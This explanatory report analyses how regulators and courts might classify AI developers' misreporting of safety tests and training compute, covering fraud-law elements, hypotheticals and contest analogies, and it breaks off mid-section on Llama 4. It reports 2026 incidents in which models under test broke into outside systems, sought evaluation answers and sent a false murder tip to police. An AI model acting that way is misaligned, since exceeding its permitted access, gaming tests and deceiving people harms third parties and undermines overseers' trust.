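# How regulators respond when AI developers misreport safety tests or leave computing power undisclosed

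## What do AI developers report about safety tests and computing power, and to whom?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish part of what they find. Some governments now require these reports, and some also impose legal duties based on how much computing power a developer used to make a model. A developer misreports when its account of the tests or the computing power is wrong, misleading or missing. Authorities then have to decide how serious the misreporting is, which can range from a copying mistake in a table that needs a correction to a lie told to raise money that can lead to a criminal trial.

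As of early December 2026, no authority or court is known to have made a final ruling that a developer of such a model misreported a safety test. There are allegations, which anyone can make, and inquiries, which an authority opens to find out whether a developer broke a rule. Only a finding, the final conclusion of an authority or court, settles that question.

### The tests and the documents about them

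The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, describes them as the most capable of a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many uses.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or whether the safeguards around it work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common type, the capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a piece of secret information on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began this kind of testing in February 2025 with 40 challenges and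 has since added other sets. Outside firms build some of the tests and help run them.

Anthropic runs these exercises without the filters and monitoring used in the public version of a model, because it wants to measure what the underlying model can do. A developer can therefore truthfully report both that a model broke into the test network and that the product on sale would block the attempt. Readers can learn little from a result unless they know which version of the model was tested, with which safeguards, and how many attempts it had. A developer that leaves out these conditions can mislead readers even if all its numbers are accurate.

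Developers usually report such results in a system card, a document published with a model to summarise its tests, results and safeguards. In the card for its Mythos 5 model, for example, Anthropic included two benchmarks on finding unknown software flaws. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way each time so that people can compare models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Frameworks consist mostly of promises, so a developer can breach one by failing to run a test, whereas the main risk of misreporting in a system card, which consists mostly of factual claims, is that it describes a test the developer never ran.

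Lawmakers have largely adopted this practice from the industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine laws, bills, codes and voluntary schemes, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. All nine shared four obligations: to adopt a safety framework, to publish it (often with redactions), to assess a model's risks, and to reduce them.

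There was no such agreement on who should check the results. In California and New York, earlier versions of the bills required developers to use outside evaluators, but lawmakers removed the requirement from the final versions. Developers in those states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, although Illinois has since made using one compulsory. In most places, then, the company that wants to release a model also chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results.

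California deliberately trusts AI companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be the wrong ones, but waiting leaves the public exposed, and the companies hold much of the expertise. An inaccurate disclosure damages this arrangement even if the model never harms anyone, because later policy will be based on the disclosed evidence.

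### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer used to produce a model. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one operation. Training a model for 100 days on ten thousand chips that each carry out 10^15 operations a second would take about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The legal thresholds are set in total operations, but CSIS mistakenly describes them as operations "per second", which is a measure of chip speed.

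A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It is appealing because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. But training compute is a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to keep the ability to revise or replace them. Which operations count toward the total is a separate question.

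Unlike a false test result, an understated compute figure can make a model appear to fall outside the law altogether and its developer appear to owe no framework or incident reports. The European Union can partly remedy this because it can also designate models below its compute threshold.

Inference compute is the number of operations a finished model uses to answer a question or take a test. A model often scores higher when it can use more compute on each task, so two developers' accurate scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if their models used different amounts.

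### Five audiences

Suppose an AI developer states, "We tested this model for help with cyberattacks, and it stayed below our danger level," and the statement is wrong. The consequences depend a good deal on who received it.

A developer that misreports a safety test in a system card makes a false statement to the public. This breaks the law only where a statute on frontier models forbids false public statements about risk, or where a more general law covers the case.

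Stricter rules apply when a developer reports safety tests or computing power in reply to a regulator's request for information. Such a request is a formal demand for documents or answers, which the regulator sends before finding any breach. A misleading reply can be an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Investors are a third audience, and a wrong statement to them may cost them money. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, nearly a third of its 335-page filing concerned risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company wrote that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Such warnings protect a company against investors who later say that nobody warned them. They also create a record, so a developer that gave investors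 this warning while promising customers dependable safeguards would have to explain the difference.

Developers report computing power to investors in dollars. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion under arrangements with SpaceXAI that run into 2029. Investors can use such figures to judge whether the company is likely to be able to pay its bills, but they can't work out how many FLOP went into a particular model, because developers also use rented capacity to serve their customers.

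Customers see developers' claims about safety tests in advertising, on sales pages or in contracts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Such cases usually concern claims that lead people to buy.

The last audience is the organisers of a benchmark or contest. They are usually private bodies with their own rules, and their main sanction is to remove the score or exclude the entrant. But a developer that advertises its ranking also makes the claim to customers, and if it includes the ranking in a prospectus, it makes the claim to investors as well.

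### Four labels

Four labels cover most of what an authority might conclude about a wrong or missing report. The examples in the table are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Example from testing | Example from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A good-faith mistake that the developer corrects once it finds it | An engineer copies an old model's refusal rate into the new system card, and the company fixes it within days of noticing | A spreadsheet omits one short training run, so the total comes out slightly low |
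| Competitive rule-breaking | Conduct that breaks rules that rivals have to follow; the answer is correction, exclusion or an administrative penalty | A contest allows one attempt at each task, but the developer lets its model try ten times and submits the best | Developers must notify the regulator when a model passes a compute threshold; rivals do so and this developer does not |
| Deceptive practice | A material statement or omission likely to mislead; civil law can punish it without proof of intent | A sales page promises independent safety testing, though the outside testers saw only an earlier and weaker version | An advertisement puts a model's training compute at a tenth of a rival's, but counts only the final training run |
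| Fraud | Deliberate deception about something material, usually to obtain money or property | Executives know that the model failed a weapons test and tell investors that it passed | Executives invent a low compute figure so that investors believe the company can build models cheaply |

A statement is "material" here if it could matter to a decision by the person or body that received it. On 3 August 2026, Anthropic amended its account of its own test incidents because it had misnamed the evaluation involved in a rival's incident. That error seems immaterial, since it is hard to see what decision it could have affected.

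The categories in the table can overlap. A sincere mistake on a sales page can still break the law on deceptive practices if it misleads buyers, because that law does not require intent. Fraud requires scienter, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or, under some laws, was reckless about whether it was true. "Competitive rule-breaking" is a descriptive term, not the name of an offence. The contest entrant in the table may also have committed fraud if there was prize money and the extra attempts were meant to deceive.

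Outsiders usually cannot tell from a company's published statement whether it is a deceptive practice or fraud. That depends on what people inside the company knew when they wrote it, so investigators ask for internal documents.

### The test incidents of 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public on 16 July, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*. Arkolith is a little-known site, but the date fits OpenAI's announcement, which refers to the previous week.

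OpenAI called these findings preliminary and later refined them. It first mentioned a "pre-release model", and a week later it said this was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI gave a longer account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Early reports tend to need clarifications like this, and if an authority treated each one as a misstatement, developers would have a reason to delay reporting.

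OpenAI said the models were trying to get the solutions to the evaluation they were taking. A score from such a run does not measure skill, and a developer that submitted it to a benchmark as an ordinary result would be misreporting. OpenAI instead described the episode publicly.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. It started on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had mistakenly believed that these tests ran without internet access. If it had said so in a system card, the statement would have been false but, by the company's account, an honest mistake.

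The Australian case took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The best evidence for the dates is the emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which does not fit these documents.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon,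 and the prime minister's office learned of it about nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained of the delay. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a second-hand Japanese report, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the breach. The company had a record of the breach by then, but Altman may not have known of it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

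On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, including one in which a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

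A company cannot report an incident it has not found, so only the time after discovery can count as late reporting. Delay before discovery points to weak monitoring. In Philadelphia, the incident went unnoticed for 72 days and unreported for another nine. In Australia, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. Whether a report was legally late depends on whether a rule set a deadline for that kind of incident. CSIS lists a 72-hour deadline in New York's law and deadlines that depend on severity in California's law and the European code of practice.

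All of these events are safety failures, but they raise a question of misreporting only where a statement about safeguards, tests or incidents was wrong or late. Official language has sometimes blurred this distinction. A White House task force described Anthropic's October incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The phrase refers to what the models did on other people's websites and is not a finding that Anthropic deceived anyone in its reports.

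Regulators are now asking about both the companies' safety failures and their statements. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands also cover marketing materials, which suggests the FTC is interested in what the companies told their customers. Australia's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

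According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the European Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since. It received the developers' replies on 24 November, the article says. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

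## What legally separates a broken rule from fraud?

An authority can show that a developer broke a reporting rule with little more than the rule and proof that the developer did not comply. Proving fraud requires more, and what must be proved differs between laws.

Four United States laws show the range:

- Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC enforces it in civil cases.
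- Rule 10b-5 bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities, such as shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it, investors can sue under it, and wilful violations can be crimes.
- The wire fraud statute makes it a crime to use electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception.
- Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes false statements to the US government.

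### Duty to disclose

The laws on frontier models require developers to report, so a developer can break them by staying silent. Fraud law is more lenient about silence, as the Supreme Court showed in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contained close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 an international body adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

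An investor sued, arguing that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the problem. The Court held unanimously that a breach of such a duty does not by itself support a private claim under part (b) of Rule 10b-5. That part covers false statements and half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical information. It does not cover pure omissions, where a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special significance.

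A developer that never mentions a model's training compute has therefore made a pure omission, and investors cannot sue under part (b) for that alone. But an announcement that training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP is a half-truth if it leaves out a further run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and readers would take the figure to be the total.

A company that simply leaves out a figure can still face other legal action. The SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, also makes a company liable for omitting a material fact that the law required it to state. The FTC can treat an omission as deceptive only if it is likely to mislead customers, and most people who buy access to a model probably assume nothing about its FLOP count.

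Silence can also acquire meaning through custom. *Novel Criminal Fraud* (Buell, 2006) imagines a seller who knows that sellers in that market normally disclose a certain defect. If the seller keeps quiet and the buyer concludes that the product doesn't have it, the seller has committed fraud. By the same reasoning, if all developers above a compute threshold published their figures, one developer's silence might imply that its model was below the threshold. A court would have to extend existing law to accept that argument.

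### Falsity and opinions

Safety reports mix facts that someone can check against the records, such as "the model solved two of the 40 tasks", with opinions, such as "we judge the risk low".

The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. Investors sued after the government challenged some of the contracts. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that an opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong. But a company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Haynes Boone's *Omnicare* (2015) adds that a company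 can also be liable if the opinion contains a false statement of fact.

The statement "we judge the risk low" could be false or misleading in three ways. It is insincere if the people making it had concluded that the risk was high. "We judge the risk low because outside testers found no problems" includes a false statement of fact if there were no outside testers. If nobody had tested the model, the bare opinion would probably mislead by omission, because readers would assume some testing lay behind it. The Court gave a similar example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

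The Court also said that investors do not expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion. A company therefore need not always reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues had none. A developer could likewise call a risk low without mentioning that one evaluator disagreed, unless the disagreement showed that the judgement lacked the basis readers would expect.

*Omnicare* interpreted Section 11, under which investors need not prove reliance or intent to defraud, as Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* notes. Federal appeals courts have since applied *Omnicare*'s reasoning to Rule 10b-5, where investors must also prove a guilty state of mind.

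### Materiality

All four laws require materiality, but the audience to whom the information must matter differs for each. For investors, the test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about information given to shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or in other words, that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a shareholder might consider important, partly because companies would then protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivial detail. It later adopted the same standard for Rule 10b-5.

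Under this test, a bad result that contradicts "we judge the risk low" is material if it would noticeably change an investor's picture of the company, for instance by making a delay to a major release likely. One high score among a hundred on an erratic test might not be material. Investors might learn little from a missing compute figure that they could not infer from the company's spending, unless the figure put the model above a legal threshold and so brought new costs.

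The FTC (2016) restated that a claim is material to consumers if it would probably affect their conduct or decisions about a product. Under section 1001, a statement is material if it could influence the government body that received it, even if that body ignored it. A slightly understated compute figure could therefore be material to an agency deciding which models to inspect but not to someone buying a coding assistant.

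The standard for wire fraud is less certain. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a painting contractor that had won work on two Philadelphia projects by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business. The business only passed on invoices from the real suppliers and added a small fee. The painting met the state's expectations, and the contractor made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

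The contractor favoured a broad test, under which a statement is material if a reasonable person would consider it important, or if the speaker knew or should have known that this particular recipient would. The government proposed a narrower test, under which the statement must go to the essence of the bargain. The Court did not choose between them because the defendants had not disputed that their lies were material. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* calls the law on this point "deeply unsettled".

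The choice of test could matter a great deal for AI contracts. Suppose a government department buys a coding assistant under a contract that requires the developer to follow its own safety framework. If the developer falsely said it had done so, the statement would probably meet the broad test. Under the narrow test, the developer could argue that the department was buying code rather than safety tests. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned similarly about the painting contracts in a separate opinion, where he doubted that the supplier requirement was essential to repairing bridges. He noted that the contracts did not require the state to withhold payment over a breach. He also thought that widespread cheating in such programmes might suggest that the government did not regard compliance as essential. Developers could make the same argument if customers habitually ignored broken safety promises.

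### State of mind

Unlike the FTC, anyone relying on the other three laws must prove a guilty state of mind. The Texas Lawbook describes a claim under part (b) of Rule 10b-5 as "scienter-based", and appeals courts generally accept recklessness as well as knowledge. Wire fraud requires a specific intent to defraud, and section 1001 applies to people who act knowingly and wilfully.

Laws on frontier models set their own standards of fault. California's law exempts some false statements made in good faith, while the European Union can fine developers for negligent violations as well as intentional ones.

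It is harder to prove that a company knew its statement was false than to prove that one person did. An engineer may have seen a bad test result that never reached the executive who approved the system card or the person who wrote it. If an authority can show only that the company's records contradicted its statement, it has good evidence that the statement was false, but not yet that it was fraudulent.

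### Money or property

Wire fraud requires that money or property be an object of the deception. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a case about a rigged competition for state-funded building work, prosecutors argued that people have a property right in information they need to control their assets. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that theory, as it recalled in *Kousisis*, because such information is not a traditional form of property. It had already ruled in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that tricking a state into issuing a gaming licence did not meet the property requirement, because the scheme interfered with the state's power to regulate rather than its property.

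Under these decisions, a lie to a regulator is not always fraud. If a developer understates its training compute solely to avoid reporting duties, it deprives the regulator of information and obstructs regulation, but it does not take the regulator's property. Section 1001 does not require that the lie be aimed at money or property, so it could apply if the regulator is a federal agency. Lies to state or foreign regulators would normally fall under other laws.

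A prosecutor might argue that the developer avoided the reporting duties to save money. That probably isn't enough, because obtaining property has to be an aim of the scheme, not just a by-product. The case for fraud would be stronger if the developer lied to avoid a fee it already owed, since the Supreme Court has allowed wire fraud prosecutions over evaded foreign taxes.

The scheme in *Kousisis* met the requirement that fraud aim at money or property, because the contractor had lied to get paid. A developer that used a false safety result to win a contract or attract investment would be in a similar position.

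### Reliance and harm

Private investors suing under Rule 10b-5 normally have to show that they relied on the deception and that it caused them an economic loss. In an efficient market, courts can presume that investors relied on the share price and therefore on the public statements that influenced it. The SEC does not have to show reliance or loss in its own cases.

According to F&I Showroom, the FTC does not have to prove that an advertisement misled anyone. It also does not have to show actual injury (Fair, 2019). Section 1001 requires neither reliance nor loss.

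The Court upheld the convictions in *Kousisis*, rejecting the defendants' argument that wire fraud requires at least an attempt to cause economic loss. It explained that the older common law had not always required a loss. Victims who sued for damages had to show one, because damages compensate for loss. Victims who wanted to cancel a contract usually did not, and neither did prosecutors charging someone with obtaining property by false pretences.

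One of the Court's examples was an 1840 Maine case in which a man traded a horse for a colt and five dollars, falsely claiming that it was a particular horse called "the Charley". The seller insisted that the horse was just as good, but the Maine court held that he had still committed a crime because his lie had induced the buyer to part with property. A customer who pays for an AI model because of an invented safety test could be a victim in the same way, even if the model works perfectly. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that such victims are injured because they spent money in reliance on lies.

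Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome in *Kousisis* but criticised the majority for seeming to abandon fraud's historic requirement of injury, according to The Federal Docket's *Kousisis v. United States*. The majority replied that losing property through deception is itself the injury.

A false statement may be a crime even if no investor could successfully sue over it, because private investors must in some respects prove more than prosecutors do. Couture (2009) calls this difference between civil and criminal securities law an anomaly.

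### Concealment after the fact

None of the four laws requires proof of a cover-up. But hiding a mistake can be strong evidence that someone knew about it, and it can be a separate offence. Section 1001 prohibits concealing a material fact from the federal government by a trick or scheme, and another federal law prohibits falsifying records to obstruct an investigation. An honest error can therefore lead to a criminal case if staff discover it and then alter the logs.

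| Element | FTC deception standard | Rule 10b-5 | Wire fraud | Section 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Not needed for a false claim; an omission has to be likely to mislead | Silence alone is not enough under part (b) | Needed if the case rests on silence | Needed if the case rests on concealment |
| Falsity | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead | An untrue statement or half-truth under part (b) | A scheme involving false or fraudulent claims or promises | A false statement, or concealment by a trick or scheme |
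| Materiality | Likely to affect a consumer's conduct or decisions | Would significantly alter an investor's "total mix" of information | Required, but the exact test is unsettled | Capable of influencing the government body |
| State of mind | No intent needed | Knowledge or, in most courts, recklessness | Intent to defraud | Knowing and wilful |
| Reliance | No | Yes for private investors, no for the SEC | No | No |
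| Money or property | No | A link to buying or selling securities | Yes, as an aim of the scheme | No |
| Harm | No proof of actual injury | Economic loss for private investors, none for the SEC | No economic loss needed | No |
| Later concealment | Not required | Not required, but evidence of intent | Not required, but evidence of intent | Not required, but can be an offence itself |

### Cheating and deceiving

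The legal scholar Stuart Green, who has written on the moral basis of white-collar crime, distinguishes cheating from deception. In his account, people cheat when they break a fair and fairly enforced rule to gain an advantage over others with whom they have a cooperative, rule-bound relationship. They deceive when they intentionally try to make someone believe something untrue.

Breaking a rule and deceiving people are separate wrongs, and a developer can commit either one alone. If it openly refuses to file a compute report that all its rivals file, in order to save money, it cheats but misleads nobody. If it invents a test result that no rule required it to publish, it deceives its readers without breaking the rules developers compete under. The first wrong mainly harms rivals, while the second harms the people who believed the developer, which is closer to what fraud law exists to prevent.

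Green's definition of cheating does not cover all rule-breaking by competitors, since a developer can miss a filing deadline through carelessness and gain nothing by it. Under his definition, an accused company could also argue that the rule was unfair, perhaps because nobody could tell which operations counted as training compute, or that the regulator enforced it against only one developer.

### New kinds of fraud and fair warning

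Legislators can't list every form of deception in advance, and a precise list would show dishonest people what they could still get away with. Courts have therefore kept the definition of fraud open. *Fraud and Federalism* (Smith, 2024) describes how federal prosecutors found increasingly novel uses for the mail fraud statute, which is closely related to the wire fraud statute, and won fraud convictions in cases as different as car emissions and college admissions.

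One objection to letting courts decide afterwards what counts as fraud is that people should be able to find out what is criminal before they act. Courts may judge old conduct by new standards, and prosecutors may choose their targets arbitrarily. Buell quotes a defence lawyer in a 2005 tax-shelter case who complained that prosecutors "are using 2005 eyes" to view conduct from the late 1990s. The objection is especially strong for AI testing, where accepted practice can change within months.

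Buell rejects some simple solutions. Courts could refuse to treat anything new as fraud, but then inventive deception would go unpunished. They could acquit anyone who did not know the conduct was criminal, but this would have the same effect for new conduct.

Buell argues that courts often ask instead whether defendants knew that other people would consider their conduct wrong, which he calls consciousness of wrongdoing. Since nobody can observe this directly, courts look for attempts to hide the conduct, which he calls badges of guilt. The idea goes back at least to a 1601 English case about a debtor who secretly transferred his possessions, in which the court counted secrecy among the signs of fraud.

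In the 1985 case *United States v. Dial*, a commodities broker knew that a client was about to place a large order and traded first for his own benefit. No rule specific to the exchange prohibited this. But he had used an account with a deliberately obscure name, and his accomplice had ordered the deletion of its records. The appeals court treated this elaborate concealment as powerful evidence of consciousness of wrongdoing, and said it therefore did not need to decide whether the same trades would have been criminal if made openly.

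Buell answers the objection by arguing that people who hide their conduct because they expect others to condemn it have had a kind of warning, even if no statute describes what they did. In his view, fraud also requires deception that causes or threatens harm, in a relationship similar to those that fraud law already covers. The Supreme Court answered a related objection in *Kousisis* by pointing to the demanding materiality requirement and stressing that the offence involves intentionally lying to get someone's money or property.

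The reply is persuasive for people who deliberately hide what they did, but it depends on interpreting their secrecy correctly. Buell concedes that people hide things for innocent reasons, and that someone unaware of the prevailing norms may do serious harm without hiding anything. AI developers have legitimate reasons to keep some test details private, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding giving attackers instructions. Secrecy towards the public is therefore weak evidence of guilt, much weaker than staff hiding a result from the company's own board or from an evaluator entitled to see it.

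### One missing test run

Suppose a developer tests ten times whether its model can break into computer networks. The developer's safety framework sets the danger threshold at 20% of tasks solved. Nine runs score between 9% and 15%, and the tenth scores 23%. The developer writes in its system card that the model stayed below the threshold in testing, and repeats this on its sales page, to a federal agency and to investors. How the law treats the claim depends largely on why the tenth run is missing.

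**(a) The developer overlooked the run.** The log was in the wrong folder, and nobody who worked on the system card knew about it. The FTC could still act over the sales page if the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. Wire fraud and section 1001 do not apply, because nobody meant to deceive or knew that the statement was false. Rule 10b-5 applies only if the staff were reckless, for example if a colleague had warned them that a log was missing and they published without looking for it. If the claim was in a registration statement, investors could sue under Section 11 without proving intent.

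**(b) The developer judged the run invalid in good faith.** Engineers found that a configuration error had given the model some of the answers, so they excluded the run. The claim now rests partly on their opinion that the run was invalid. Under *Omnicare*'s reasoning, the claim is defensible if the engineers sincerely held that opinion and had the kind of basis readers would expect. The system card would be safer if it disclosed the exclusion, and false if it claimed all ten runs had stayed below 20%. Investigators would want to know whether the engineers had checked the nine low-scoring runs for the same error, because their good faith would be harder to believe if they had looked for faults only in the run they disliked. The FTC does not need to disprove good faith, but it would struggle to show that leaving out a truly invalid run misled customers about anything material.

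**(c) The developer knowingly left the run out.** Managers accepted that the run was valid and omitted it because it looked bad. The claim is a deliberate falsehood or half-truth. It could violate section 1001 if it was capable of influencing the agency, and Rule 10b-5 if it was material to investors. The FTC could act on the same basis as in (a), with better evidence. Wire fraud depends on what the managers were trying to obtain. *Kousisis* supports a conviction if they wanted to win a contract or raise money, but *Cleveland* and *Ciminelli* would make one difficult if they only wanted to avoid closer regulation.

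**(d) The developer altered the run and showed it to investors.** An executive changes 23% to 13% in the log and presents all ten results to potential investors. This is the clearest case of fraud. The executive knows the result is false and uses it to get the investors' money, and the alteration makes an innocent explanation very hard to believe. Both Rule 10b-5 and the wire fraud statute could apply. A later profit on the investment would not defeat the wire fraud charge, although investors who lost nothing could not recover damages under Rule 10b-5. Section 1001 would apply only to what the developer told the federal agency. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the score was material, and a chief executive who repeated it without knowing about the alteration would lack the intent that wire fraud requires.

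## How have comparable cases been classified in contests and other industries?

No court is known to have applied these legal tests to a frontier developer's safety report, so the closest guidance comes from cases in which companies misreported other things. In three well-known cases, the organiser of a contest or ranking handled the matter without a public authority. Two organisers found a breach of their rules, and the third only criticised the company's conduct. In three other cases, US prosecutors charged a company with a crime.

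### Baidu and the ImageNet contest

The ImageNet contest compared computer programs that recognise objects in photographs. Entrants sent their programs' answers to a test server, which checked them against correct answers the entrants could not see and returned a score. The rules allowed two submissions a week.

A team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, used extra accounts to get around ImageNet's limit on submissions. ImageNet (2015) counted at least 30 accounts and at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a period in which the rule allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March 2015.

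A team that submits many slightly different programs can keep the one with the best score, even if it won by luck, and can use the scores to decide what to work on next, which gradually fits its program to the test. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Baidu led Google by only 0.22 percentage points, so the extra submissions could have decided the ranking, much as undisclosed inference compute can.

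The contest's organisers decided the case themselves, eight days after they noticed the irregularities. They called the conduct a violation of the test server's regulations and told Baidu's team its results were not directly comparable with other teams'. They also asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months. AIwire (2015) calls this a disqualification, although the organisers worded it as a request.

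The organisers made no finding about intent. In an earlier notice, ImageNet had said that the team exceeded the limit "by creating and using multiple ImageNet accounts", which is hard to do by accident. But the organisers did not need to decide whether the team had meant to cheat, because its results were unreliable either way.

Baidu's team apologised for what it called a mistake. An internal inquiry then blamed a team leader, and the company dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist who had signed the apology. Wu told AIwire that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

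### Red Bull and Formula One's cost cap

Formula One limits how much each team can spend in a year. Teams add up their own costs, excluding categories the rules exempt, and report the total to the FIA, the sport's governing body. For 2021, Red Bull reported £114.3 million, below the cap of £118.0 million.

The FIA found that Red Bull had wrongly excluded or adjusted £5.6 million of costs. With those costs included, the team exceeded the cap by £1,864,000, or 1.6%. Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* lists errors under 13 headings, including catering, bonuses, travel and a clerical error. The FIA also accepted that Red Bull would have been £432,652 over the cap, or 0.37%, if it had treated a tax credit correctly.

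Formula One's financial rules grade breaches by type and size:

- A **procedural breach** is a failure in reporting, such as a late or inaccurate filing.
- A **minor overspend** exceeds the cap by less than 5%.
- A **material overspend** exceeds it by 5% or more. The team must then lose championship points and can lose its place in the championship.

In Formula 1, the racing team Williams committed a procedural breach by missing the filing deadline of 31 March 2022. It disclosed this voluntarily and paid $25,000. Red Bull committed both a procedural breach and a minor overspend.

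The overspend grades depend on how far a team exceeded the cap, which can differ greatly from the size of its reporting error. Red Bull's reporting error was three times its overspend. A team that made the same error but stayed under the cap would have committed only a procedural breach.

Red Bull accepted a settlement in October 2022, paying $7 million and losing 10% of its aerodynamic testing allowance for 12 months. The allowance covers both wind tunnel tests and computer simulations of airflow, known as computational fluid dynamics. The FIA sets each team's allowance as a percentage of standard limits, based on its championship position. In the FIA's example, a team entitled to 70% of those limits would get 63% after the penalty.

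The FIA said it had no evidence of bad faith, dishonesty, fraud or wilful concealment. It also took into account that the team had cooperated and that 2021 was the first year these complicated rules fully applied. Because the case ended in a settlement, no adjudication panel tested those conclusions.

AI developers also add up their own training compute, so they could get into similar disputes about which operations to include.

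### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena or Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena score for one of them, Maverick. But the version on the leaderboard differed from the one the public could download.

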